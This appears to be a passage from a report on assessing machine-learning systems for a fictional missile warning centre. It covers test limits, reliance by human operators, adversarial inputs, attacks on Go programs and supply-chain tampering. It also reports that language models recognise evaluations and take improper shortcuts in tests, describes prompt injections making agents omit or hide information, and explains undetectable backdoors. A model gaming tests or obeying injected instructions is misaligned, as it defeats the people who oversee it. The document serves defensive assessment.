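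The tests must also be representative. Suppose the 3,000 trials are independent but the simulator leaves out a kind of attack that would make up 5 percent of real attacks. The model could miss every one of those, so the tests can show only that the overall miss rate is below about 5.1 percent. Running another million trials on the same simulator would barely lower that limit.

Leaving cases out can make a model look better than it is in hospitals too. Version 2 of the sepsis model gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. At Michigan, these were 30 percent of all sepsis cases. A threshold that catches 60 percent of the remaining cases therefore catches only about 42 percent of all cases, though doctors may well notice many of the early ones without the model.

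### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a model that sorts infrared recordings, a language model may detect from the wording of a task that it is being tested. In December 2026, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on tests of new models before their release. In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching their US counterparts within a few months.

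The 96 percent figure makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence about behaviour in service, because the model may distinguish between the two situations. It doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in 96 percent of runs, since it may have considered the possibility that it was being tested and carried on as usual.

Studies conflict on how awareness of being evaluated affects a model's behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

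peralice found a large effect from a single added sentence. It told Claude Fable 5.2 that the task was part of a benchmark measuring the behaviour of AI agents. The share of runs in which the model took an improper shortcut fell from 34 to 7 percent. With the older Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, so peralice calls the results very tentative. They may also be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the sentence hinted at what the test was measuring as well as revealing that it was a test.

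Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that they recognize when they are being tested. In 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, its reviewers linked such signs to a specific choice the model made, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse. An assessor needs to know this to correct a test result.

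Without it, a flawless run of 3,000 trials puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for situations that the model would treat like the trials. For the report-drafting model, an assessor could replay real alarms in their original format, vary the purpose given in the instructions, and compare the results with a sample of reports from ordinary shifts. However, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because Mythos 5 reasoned in the same way when its targets were real.

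### Sandia's test procedure

Smith and colleagues set out a procedure for testing a learned model as part of the system around it. It has eight steps:

1. Agree on the goal, the scope and the threats to consider.
2. Appoint a team independent of the developers and of the people who will use the system.
3. Gather documents and interview the developers.
4. Find every point where data or settings can affect the model.
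5. Identify possible weaknesses and plan how to test them.
6. Carry out the tests and record their effects on the rest of the system.
7. Work out what those effects would mean for the system's purpose.
8. Report the findings, the remedies and anything the team could not assess.

The team's independence is meant to protect it from pressure, such as the threat of career damage for reporting bad news. To measure performance, the team inspects the training and test data, compares them with data from where the model is used, and reviews the code. It then repeats the training and testing itself, examines any explanations and measures of uncertainty, and documents the risks. Smith and colleagues rate the training data, test data and source code as critical, meaning that the team can't do this work satisfactorily without them. They also suggest that a simpler model may be preferable if it meets the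 requirements and is easier to assess.

Their scoring guide rates four areas as high, medium or low risk. For the warning system, the ratings might be:

| Area | Evidence | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Well documented, but with no recordings of real attacks | High |
| Model | Other engineers can reproduce the results, but a realistic test set is hard to obtain | Medium |
| Performance in use | Engineers monitor changes in the recordings but have no plan for updating the model | Medium |
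| Trust | The model gives no explanation or tested measure of uncertainty, and has no defences against attack | High |

The guide has no numerical pass mark and no limit on how many high ratings a system can have and still enter service. It dates from 2023 and doesn't cover whether a model can recognise a test. An assessor would have to add the 99 percent detection rate, the number of independent trials behind it and, for any language model, a comparison between test and real use. A working process for updating the model could lower the third rating within months. The first rating would stay high however much the developers spent on simulation. The final report would have to list the detection of real attacks among the things the team could not assess.

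## Testing whether the model can be manipulated

Flawless trials are less reassuring when the model faces an adversary, because an adversary doesn't choose events at random. Suppose the warning model misses one launch in 10,000. If an enemy works out what makes that launch different, the model could miss every launch the enemy makes. An assessor therefore needs a second set of tests, in which a skilled team tries to make the finished model fail.

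Manipulation of a trained model takes three main forms:

| | What the attacker needs | What the duty officer sees | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered input | Control over the scene that the sensors record, or over the data on their way to the model | No alarm, or an alarm that looks normal | Detection rates against a team that designed its attacks for this version of the model |
| Hidden instructions | A way to put text into something a language model will read | A fluent report with something false or missing | Success rates on the complete system, for one attempt and for many |
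| Tampering with the model or its software | The ability to change files at the warning centre or at a supplier | Often nothing, but sometimes slow screens or a flood of alarms | Proof that the files in service are the ones the team tested |

### Why many tiny changes can add up

Imagine a much simpler warning model that multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a fixed weight and adds the results:

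score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The alarm sounds if the score is above zero. The image has 10,000 pixels, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one pixel by 0.01, which is too little for an analyst to notice, moves the score by 0.0001. But if all 10,000 pixels change by that amount and every change lowers the score, the score drops by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. A launch that scored 0.8 would then score −0.2 and no longer set off the alarm.

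Random sensor noise of the same size has far less effect than a deliberate alteration, because most of the increases and decreases in pixel values cancel out. Its typical effect is about √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundredth as much. The model could therefore pass a test on thousands of noisy images and still fail on one carefully altered image. With a million pixels, the alteration would have 1,000 times the effect of noise.

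In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues published the image of the school bus that a network mistook for an ostrich, and in 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues offered roughly this linear explanation. The image classifiers in those papers are long obsolete, but newer systems have the same weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) still listed image classifiers, language models and Go programs as systems that fail catastrophically on adversarial inputs.

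An enemy outside the warning network can only change the scene the satellite observes, through the camouflage, concealment and deception that the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) describes. This gives much cruder control than the example assumes, because the enemy can't edit individual pixels. The enemy would also need to know how the model responds. Keeping the model secret helps, but the committee warns that an attack developed on a more accessible model may also work on the real target.

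### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program purely to beat KataGo. It won 97 percent of 1,000 games, even though KataGo searched about 4,096 positions per move, more than enough for superhuman play.

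The attacker is weak enough at Go that amateurs can beat it. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, a danger that a human would notice. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent, often until one move before the capture. An operator who relied on this estimate would have had almost no warning.

The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its parameters. Training the attacker took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker also won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, though it had never trained against either program. A Go expert on the team then learned the attacker's strategy from game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 percent of their games.

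KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. Tseng and colleagues tested the improved versions, along with two defences of their own, by training new attackers against each:

| Program | Defence | Positions searched per move | Wins for a new attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Training on examples of the attack | 4,096 | 65% |
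| KataGo, May 2024 | More examples, including some from later attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Modified KataGo | Nine rounds of new attacks and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| New Go program | A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attackers captured rings of stones, and the differences between their methods barely affect how hard the attack is for a human to stop. Another attacker found a new trick, which gets the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. This attacker won 91 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

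Searching more positions per move makes KataGo harder to beat, but slower. According to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the project by the research organisation FAR.AI, the attacker that won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 version won only 27 percent when KataGo searched 16 times as many positions. But the original attacker had still won 72 percent of 50 games against the 2022 version at 10 million positions per move, a search that can take over an hour on a good home computer.

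The defences worked much better against attacks the developers already knew. The original attacker never beat the version trained on its games. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining two designs significantly reduced that attacker's average success rate from 70 percent. But this doesn't show how the network would do against an attacker trained to beat it. A supplier who reports only that a patched model survives known attacks has left out this more important test.

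The warning model differs from KataGo in ways that favour the defender. An enemy can't practise against it millions of times without stealing a copy, and a launch that fails to fool the model could start a war. But many years without a known attack would not be reassuring, because enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weakness.

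### Instructions hidden in documents

The language model that drafts the duty officer's reports is easier for an attacker to reach. If it reads maintenance notices and foreign news stories along with the centre's own logs, a prompt injection hidden in one of those documents could make it leave a sensor fault out of its report. The attacker only needs a way to get that document into the model's input, and doesn't need a password or a copy of the model.

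The attack is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. Developers can mark which parts come from the user and train the model to give them priority, but this training doesn't guarantee that the model will do so every time.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if it caused a harmful action and left no sign of it in the model's final answer. In one case, an assistant marked an urgent email as read and omitted it from a summary that otherwise looked normal. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

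The contestants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action to aim for, so real attackers would probably succeed less often per attempt. But attacks with a low success rate can still work in many scenarios. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that produce compliance paperwork from documents, and found that attacks succeeded 10.7 percent of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 89.7 percent against Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model with openly available parameters, the sort that an organisation can run on a closed network. An assessor shouldn't assume that an offline system resists hidden instructions, because it still takes in documents that could contain them.

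Sonnet 5's average of 10.7 percent also combines very different success rates. Four kinds of attack succeeded at most 5 percent of the time, so at least one other kind must have succeeded much more often than the average. If that is the kind that matters to the warning centre, the average understates the risk.

More capable models aren't reliably harder to manipulate. *INFUSE* (2026) found that 19.6 percent of attack runs succeeded on average, but the rate was 26.3 percent for GPT-5 and 8.4 percent for the smaller GPT-5 Nano.

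An attacker can also try more than once. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for a set of strong attacks. The last column shows what the success rate would be after k attempts if each attempt independently had a 4.7 percent chance of success, which is 1 − (1 − 0.047)ᵏ.

| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
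| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The measured rate rises more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because almost every attempt fails in some situations, while a few attempts are enough in others. An assessor should therefore ask for rates measured after different numbers of attempts, instead of calculating them from the first rate.

The best recent models are harder to manipulate. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 0.05 percent of the time when attacks came directly through chat, but 3.77 percent when they came through outside content. The second figure is the relevant one for a system that reads documents. OpenAI describes its later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than Sol, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external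 test.

Safeguards around a model can matter as much as the model itself. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.7 percent of the time without two extra layers of software and never with them. One layer scans incoming material for hidden instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions. VentureBeat reports a similar drop for a browser agent using Opus 4.8, from 31.5 to 0.5 percent.

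The Opus 4.8 agent had no failures in 129 test environments with its safeguards on and its step-by-step reasoning off. By the 3/n rule, up to about 2.3 percent of similar environments could still be vulnerable. In a test of the earlier Opus 4.6, also covered by VentureBeat, safeguards lowered attackers' success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6 to 57.1 percent.

### Tampering with the model or its software

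Someone who can change the warning model's file could make the model miss a launch by altering a few parameters, without having to disguise the launch itself. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a 2025 review from Sandia, describes how such changes could come from outside.

In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing pretrained models. Opening one could run hidden code on the user's computer. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* reports that such files were still appearing a year later. In late 2022, an attacker published a malicious package under the name of a component used by PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. Some users' computers installed the false package automatically, and it collected usernames and private files.

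An attack can also stay dormant until a routine step in deployment. Engineers often compress models to run on smaller hardware, and researchers have built models that behave normally until someone compresses them. Testing the original file would miss the attack. If the warning centre runs a compressed version, the assessor has to test that version.

The most useful evidence is a digital fingerprint of the exact file that passed the tests and a record that the file in service has the same one. The assessor should also ask for a list of all the software the model depends on, signed updates, and proof that engineers first opened any outside model on an isolated computer. As with the archive's recordings, a matching fingerprint can't show that the file was sound to begin with.

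### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Even a thorough inspection may fail to detect manipulation by a dishonest supplier. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get the decision it wants on any application by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

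They proved two main results, both under standard cryptographic assumptions. The first concerns an inspector who can run the model but can't look inside it. A dishonest supplier can add a backdoor to any classifier so that an inspector without the key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree. The method uses digital signatures, and finding such an input would be about as hard as forging a signature, so running more test cases would not help.

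The second result assumes the inspector has the complete model and its training data. For two relatively simple kinds of model, a supplier can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, and no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The proof doesn't cover the large networks behind today's language models, nor does it show that anyone has planted such a backdoor in a working system. Inspection may still catch careless attackers, including many who poison data.

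Retraining isn't a sure remedy either, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training. Checking the training process is more promising. The warning system's owner could supply the random numbers itself and require proof that the supplier ran the agreed program on the agreed data. That works if the supplier provides only computing power, but is much harder if the owner also depends on the supplier's expertise. For a high-consequence system, that difficulty is a good reason to train the final model in-house, even if the result is slightly less accurate.

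### What each defence guarantees

| Defence | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Nothing beyond what tests have measured | New attacks, including variants of old ones |
| Certified bounds | No change below a stated size will alter the answer to a given input | Larger changes, other kinds of change, and answers that were wrong already |
| Separating instructions from data | If ordinary software enforces it, text in a document can't trigger a forbidden action | False statements in the document, and harmful use of permitted actions |
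| Independent sensors | Fooling one sensor isn't enough, provided that the others are always checked | Attacks or faults that affect all the sensors |
| Access control | If it works as designed, only authorised people and programs can change the files | Insiders, stolen passwords, and anything an enemy does in front of the sensors |

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. OpenAI did this on a very large scale for GPT-5.6. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacking model that trained alongside many defending models and improved as they did. The attacker could also attack working systems, and it got an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut a price to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

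After training on those attacks, GPT-5.6 failed less than 4 percent of the time in one new exercise. On harder sets of attacks that the developers had kept out of training, it resisted between just over 50 percent and 89 percent of attacks, though some of the recorded failures were scoring errors. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved".

The number of attacks used is a poor measure of this kind of training. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. An assessor should ask how many different kinds of attack the developers used. The National Academies committee says that making a model more robust often lowers its ordinary performance, so the warning system's detection and false-alarm rates need to be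 measured again after training.

For the simple linear model, a certified bound guarantees that no change of up to 0.01 per pixel can move the score by more than 1. A launch that scores 1.2 will therefore set off the alarm whatever the attacker does within that limit. If the attacker can change each pixel by 0.02, the score can move by 2 and the guarantee no longer applies. Cloud hiding a real missile, or a decoy fire, could change thousands of pixels by far more than 0.02.

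For complex networks, one approach adds random noise to the input so that small deliberate changes have less effect. Goldwasser and colleagues found that this can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes can be. However, an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a larger change, and adding enough noise to counter it could make the model useless. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a dishonest supplier could supply a model that no efficient test could distinguish from a perfectly robust one, even if every input had a nearby version that fooled the supplied model. A supplier's assurance that it used a robust training method therefore cannot replace a bound on the delivered model's sensitivity to small changes.

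A weak way to separate instructions from data is to label outside text and ask the model not to obey it. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), one such defence, Spotlight, lowered the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 11.1 to 8.1 percent but left the rate against Kimi K2.5 at about 17 percent. A stronger way is to use ordinary software to limit what the model can do after reading a document, and Dziemian and colleagues call for such designs. At the warning centre, the report-drafting model could be allowed to write a draft but not to send it, delete a log or change an alarm threshold, though an injected instruction could still make the draft misleading.

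Independent sensors protect the warning system against false alarms better than against misses, because the officer consults the radar only after the infrared model raises an alarm. To guard against misses, the radar needs to be able to alert the officer directly. It also shouldn't share software or a supplier with the infrared system, since one corrupted update could then disable both.

### Whether an attacker would choose an ordinary break-in

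The National Academies committee found that most research on attacks assumed unrestricted access to the model, which ordinary protections on military systems should prevent. It called strong cyber defence the first line of protection and recommended that the Air Force extend "zero trust" security to all its AI systems. This approach keeps checking the identity and permissions of every user and device. The Sandia review also rates conventional attacks as often more practical, but only for someone who already has access to the computers.

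An intruder inside the warning network could delay the alarm, flood the officer with false ones or replace the model, and would have little reason to calculate subtle changes to an image. For the infrared model, an ordinary break-in or a corrupted supplier therefore seems the more likely route, and access control deserves attention before expensive adversarial training. But a state already planning an attack might also try to disguise its launches, which requires no break-in and leaves nothing in the access logs.

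The argument is weaker for the report-drafting model. The committee wrote in 2023, before most of these tests of prompt injection, and an attacker who can get a document into the model's input may not need to break into the system. Limits on what this model is permitted to do should come first. The committee also found that it was not well understood how attacks affect people working with AI. A successful injection does little harm if the officer notices that the report contradicts the log, so the officer's habits need testing too.

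## Measuring how far operators rely on the system

The duty officer at the fictional warning centre is a useful check on the model only if the officer responds differently to its right and wrong outputs. Reporting every alarm would only add delay, and the model would be pointless if the officer dismissed them all.

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice, as when the model flags the refinery fire and the officer reports an attack without checking the radar. In an error of omission, the operator misses something because the system did not flag it, as when a real launch scores 0.75, no alarm appears, and the officer never checks the radar. Both are forms of over-reliance. The opposite mistake is unjustified distrust, also called algorithm aversion, in which the operator rejects a correct output that the evidence supported.

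### The flight-simulator experiment

Much of the research builds on *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). The researchers asked 80 students to track a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half the students also had a computer aid that told them when and how to respond. The researchers warned these students that the aid sometimes failed but the gauges and map were always right.

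The aid worked on 88 of 100 events. It stayed silent on six others and gave a wrong instruction on the remaining six. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the average results:

| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Right responses on the 88 events where the aid worked | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the six that the aid did not flag | 2.4 (41%) | 0.2 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.9 (65%) | Not applicable |
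| Right responses on all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, students gave about 11 more right responses on the events where it worked and about six fewer on the 12 events where it failed, so they did better with it overall. But if mistakes on those 12 events had been more than 1.8 times as serious as mistakes on the others, the students would have done better without it.

Students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do.

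Professional pilots showed a similar gap between belief and behaviour. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a display showed a false engine fire warning. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, although they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots also tended to "remember" supporting signs that had not been there, so an investigator who relied on interviews might conclude that they had checked for other evidence of a fire.

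### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest medical experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

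| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI system was simulated. The study design could also have distorted the results in either direction. The high error rate of 30 percent might have made the radiologists more wary than usual, while the ten correct suggestions at the start encouraged trust.

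Omission errors appear in mammography too. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI missed the cancer. Readers also spent less time looking at those cancers. This is the more worrying result for the warning centre because nobody there checks unflagged events.

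Language models can do similar damage. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and much of the benefit disappeared when the suggestions were biased.

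A trial in working clinics was more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes from physicians who had a chatbot's assistance with notes from those who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two groups, which suggests that physicians were not copying the chatbot's assessments. However, comparing whole groups of notes could easily miss a few physicians who accepted a rare but dangerous error.

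Physicians can also benefit too little from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians a language model and others only their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Distrust is one possible explanation, but some physicians may have asked the model unhelpful questions.

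### Civilians, cadets and nuclear advisers

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on national-security decisions, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

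People who knew the least about AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after receiving AI advice. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge leads to overconfidence.

Changing an answer isn't necessarily over-reliance, though, since the advice might be right. The participants had averaged 53 percent in practice rounds, where guessing would give 50 percent. Because they did little better than guessing, they had good reason to consider a supposedly trained system's advice.

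Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

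The two groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 percent of trials, but these figures are probably too high. The paper describes counting only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but its 516 cadet trials are close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, about 524 (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9, since four of the nine test conditions involved wrong or right AI advice). Many cadets counted as rejecting right advice had probably already given the same answer.

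The cadets' military training may explain why they followed wrong advice less often, but the comparison can't establish that, because they also knew more about AI and took the test three years later than the civilians. The experiment did not measure errors of omission.

Evidence from a nuclear setting points toward distrust of AI. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise in which players advised a national leader during a crisis between four fictional countries. The players had more confidence in human sources than in AI decision aids. Some argued that leaders have learned how much to doubt intelligence from human sources but not how much to doubt a machine's output. Several others warned that people may overestimate how accurate human-sourced intelligence is.

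The exercise did not measure the size of this gap. AI researchers took part and asked searching technical questions, and the organisers think decision-makers without such expertise would probably have produced very different results. The players also had time for long discussions, unlike an officer with five minutes. The exercise is good evidence that senior advisers may discount AI advice, but not that the officer below them will.

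### What drives over-reliance and distrust

People tend to stop checking a system that has a good track record. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving a model can therefore make people less likely to catch its remaining errors.

Frequent false alarms make operators distrust the system's alarms. After three years at the warning centre, an officer will have dismissed some 30 alarms and probably been right every time. The officer could still over-rely on the model when it raises no alarm, so an assessor should measure distrust of alarms and reliance on their absence separately.

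Workload and time pressure make checking harder. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the difficult rounds. Each extra right answer in the practice rounds lowered the rate by about one point, so people with more evidence of their own ability relied on the AI less. Pressure can also reduce reliance. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes an air traffic controller who receives a recommendation that takes too long to understand. The controller may adopt it anyway or learn to ignore the system.

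The display matters because it determines which action is easiest. Aviation Today mentions a study in which 75 percent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 percent of crews with paper checklists. If the warning centre's screen shows a large red "0.83" and the radar picture is two menus away, some officers will skip the radar when they are busy. People may also feel that the machine shares their responsibility. In Skitka's experiment, students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

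### Measuring reliance at the warning centre

To measure reliance, an assessor needs recordings whose right answers are known, shown with a mixture of right and wrong model outputs. For each recording, the officer gives a first judgement, sees the model's output and then makes a final decision. Only recordings where the first judgement and the output disagree reveal whether the officer follows the model. The assessor then calculates two rates:

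- wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs that contradicted the first judgement
- right outputs accepted ÷ all right outputs that contradicted it

Neither rate means much without the other. Suppose three officers take the test:

| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 98% | 90% | Over-reliance |
| Officer B | 40% | 35% | Distrust |
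| Officer C | 95% | 20% | Neither is severe |

Officer B accepts far fewer wrong outputs than Officer A but is hardly better at telling them from right ones.

Asking for a first judgement may change the officer's behaviour, because it makes them think before seeing the score. If officers normally see the score straight away, some trials should also show it straight away. The assessor can then compare decisions from those trials with those of officers who see the same recordings without any model output.

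The assessor needs separate trials to measure errors of omission. These can include launches that the model failed to flag, with the assessor counting how many the officers find with and without the model running. Skitka and colleagues could attribute missed events to the aid only because half of their students worked without it.

The share of wrong outputs is difficult to choose because officers will soon become suspicious if 30 percent are wrong, but at 1 percent, 1,000 trials will contain only ten errors. One compromise is to spread a few wrong outputs over months of simulator sessions, some of them at the end of a night shift or while officers are handling two other problems. These sessions should run on equipment that cannot send reports up the chain of command, so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack.

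Small samples give imprecise error rates. If an officer accepts five of 20 wrong outputs, the measured rate is 25 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 49 percent. Under the rule for flawless tests, an officer would have to dismiss 59 false alarms in a row to show a failure rate below one in 20. Twelve officers who dismissed five each would provide 60 trials, but one careless officer could go unnoticed in the combined result.

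Larwood and colleagues also suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance once the system is in use. This takes little effort, but an officer who accepts 99 percent of a very accurate model's outputs may be checking every one or none of them, and evaluators can tell which only from how the officer handles the wrong outputs.

### When a human check adds errors

Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases. A human reviewer corrects 12 of them but also overrides 30 right answers.

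| | Model alone | Model with reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors that remain | 20 | 8 |
| Right answers changed to wrong ones | 0 | 30 |
| Total errors | 20 | 38 |

The reviewer catches 60 percent of the model's errors and spoils only about 3 percent of its right answers, which sounds like a good record. But there are 980 right answers to spoil and only 20 errors to correct. Review lowers the number of errors only if

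e × c > (1 − e) × w

where e is the model's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w is the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Here the left side is 0.012 and the right side is 0.030. To break even, the reviewer could spoil no more than 12 of the 980 right answers, or 1.2 percent.

A reviewer will find it harder to improve on the results of a better model. If the model made only five errors in 1,000 cases and the reviewer's rates stayed the same, the reviewer would correct three errors and introduce about 30 new ones.

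Review can still be worthwhile if the errors it removes are worse than the ones it adds. Suppose the model's 20 errors are all cancers missed on scans, and the 30 wrong overrides send healthy patients for a second scan. The hospital then finds 12 more cancers but does 30 unnecessary scans. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, this is worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than 2.5 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, which it surely is. If instead the overrides caused 30 missed cancers and the corrections prevented 12 unnecessary scans, the review would do serious harm.

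A hospital can encourage the first pattern, for example by letting one doctor add a patient to the follow-up list but requiring two to remove a patient the model has flagged. The warning centre can't safely err in either direction, so its assessor has to count the two kinds of error separately and compare each with its own limit.

### Loss of skill

An operator who relies on a model for long enough may become worse at the task without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They looked only at the 1,443 patients examined without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

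Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before exposure to AI and 22.4 percent after. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills Endoscopists* gives a wide plausible range for the drop, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as saying that every doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the drop was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates.

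The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the patients whom doctors examined without the AI after its introduction may have differed from those they examined before. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other differences could explain some of it. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect would grow or fade.

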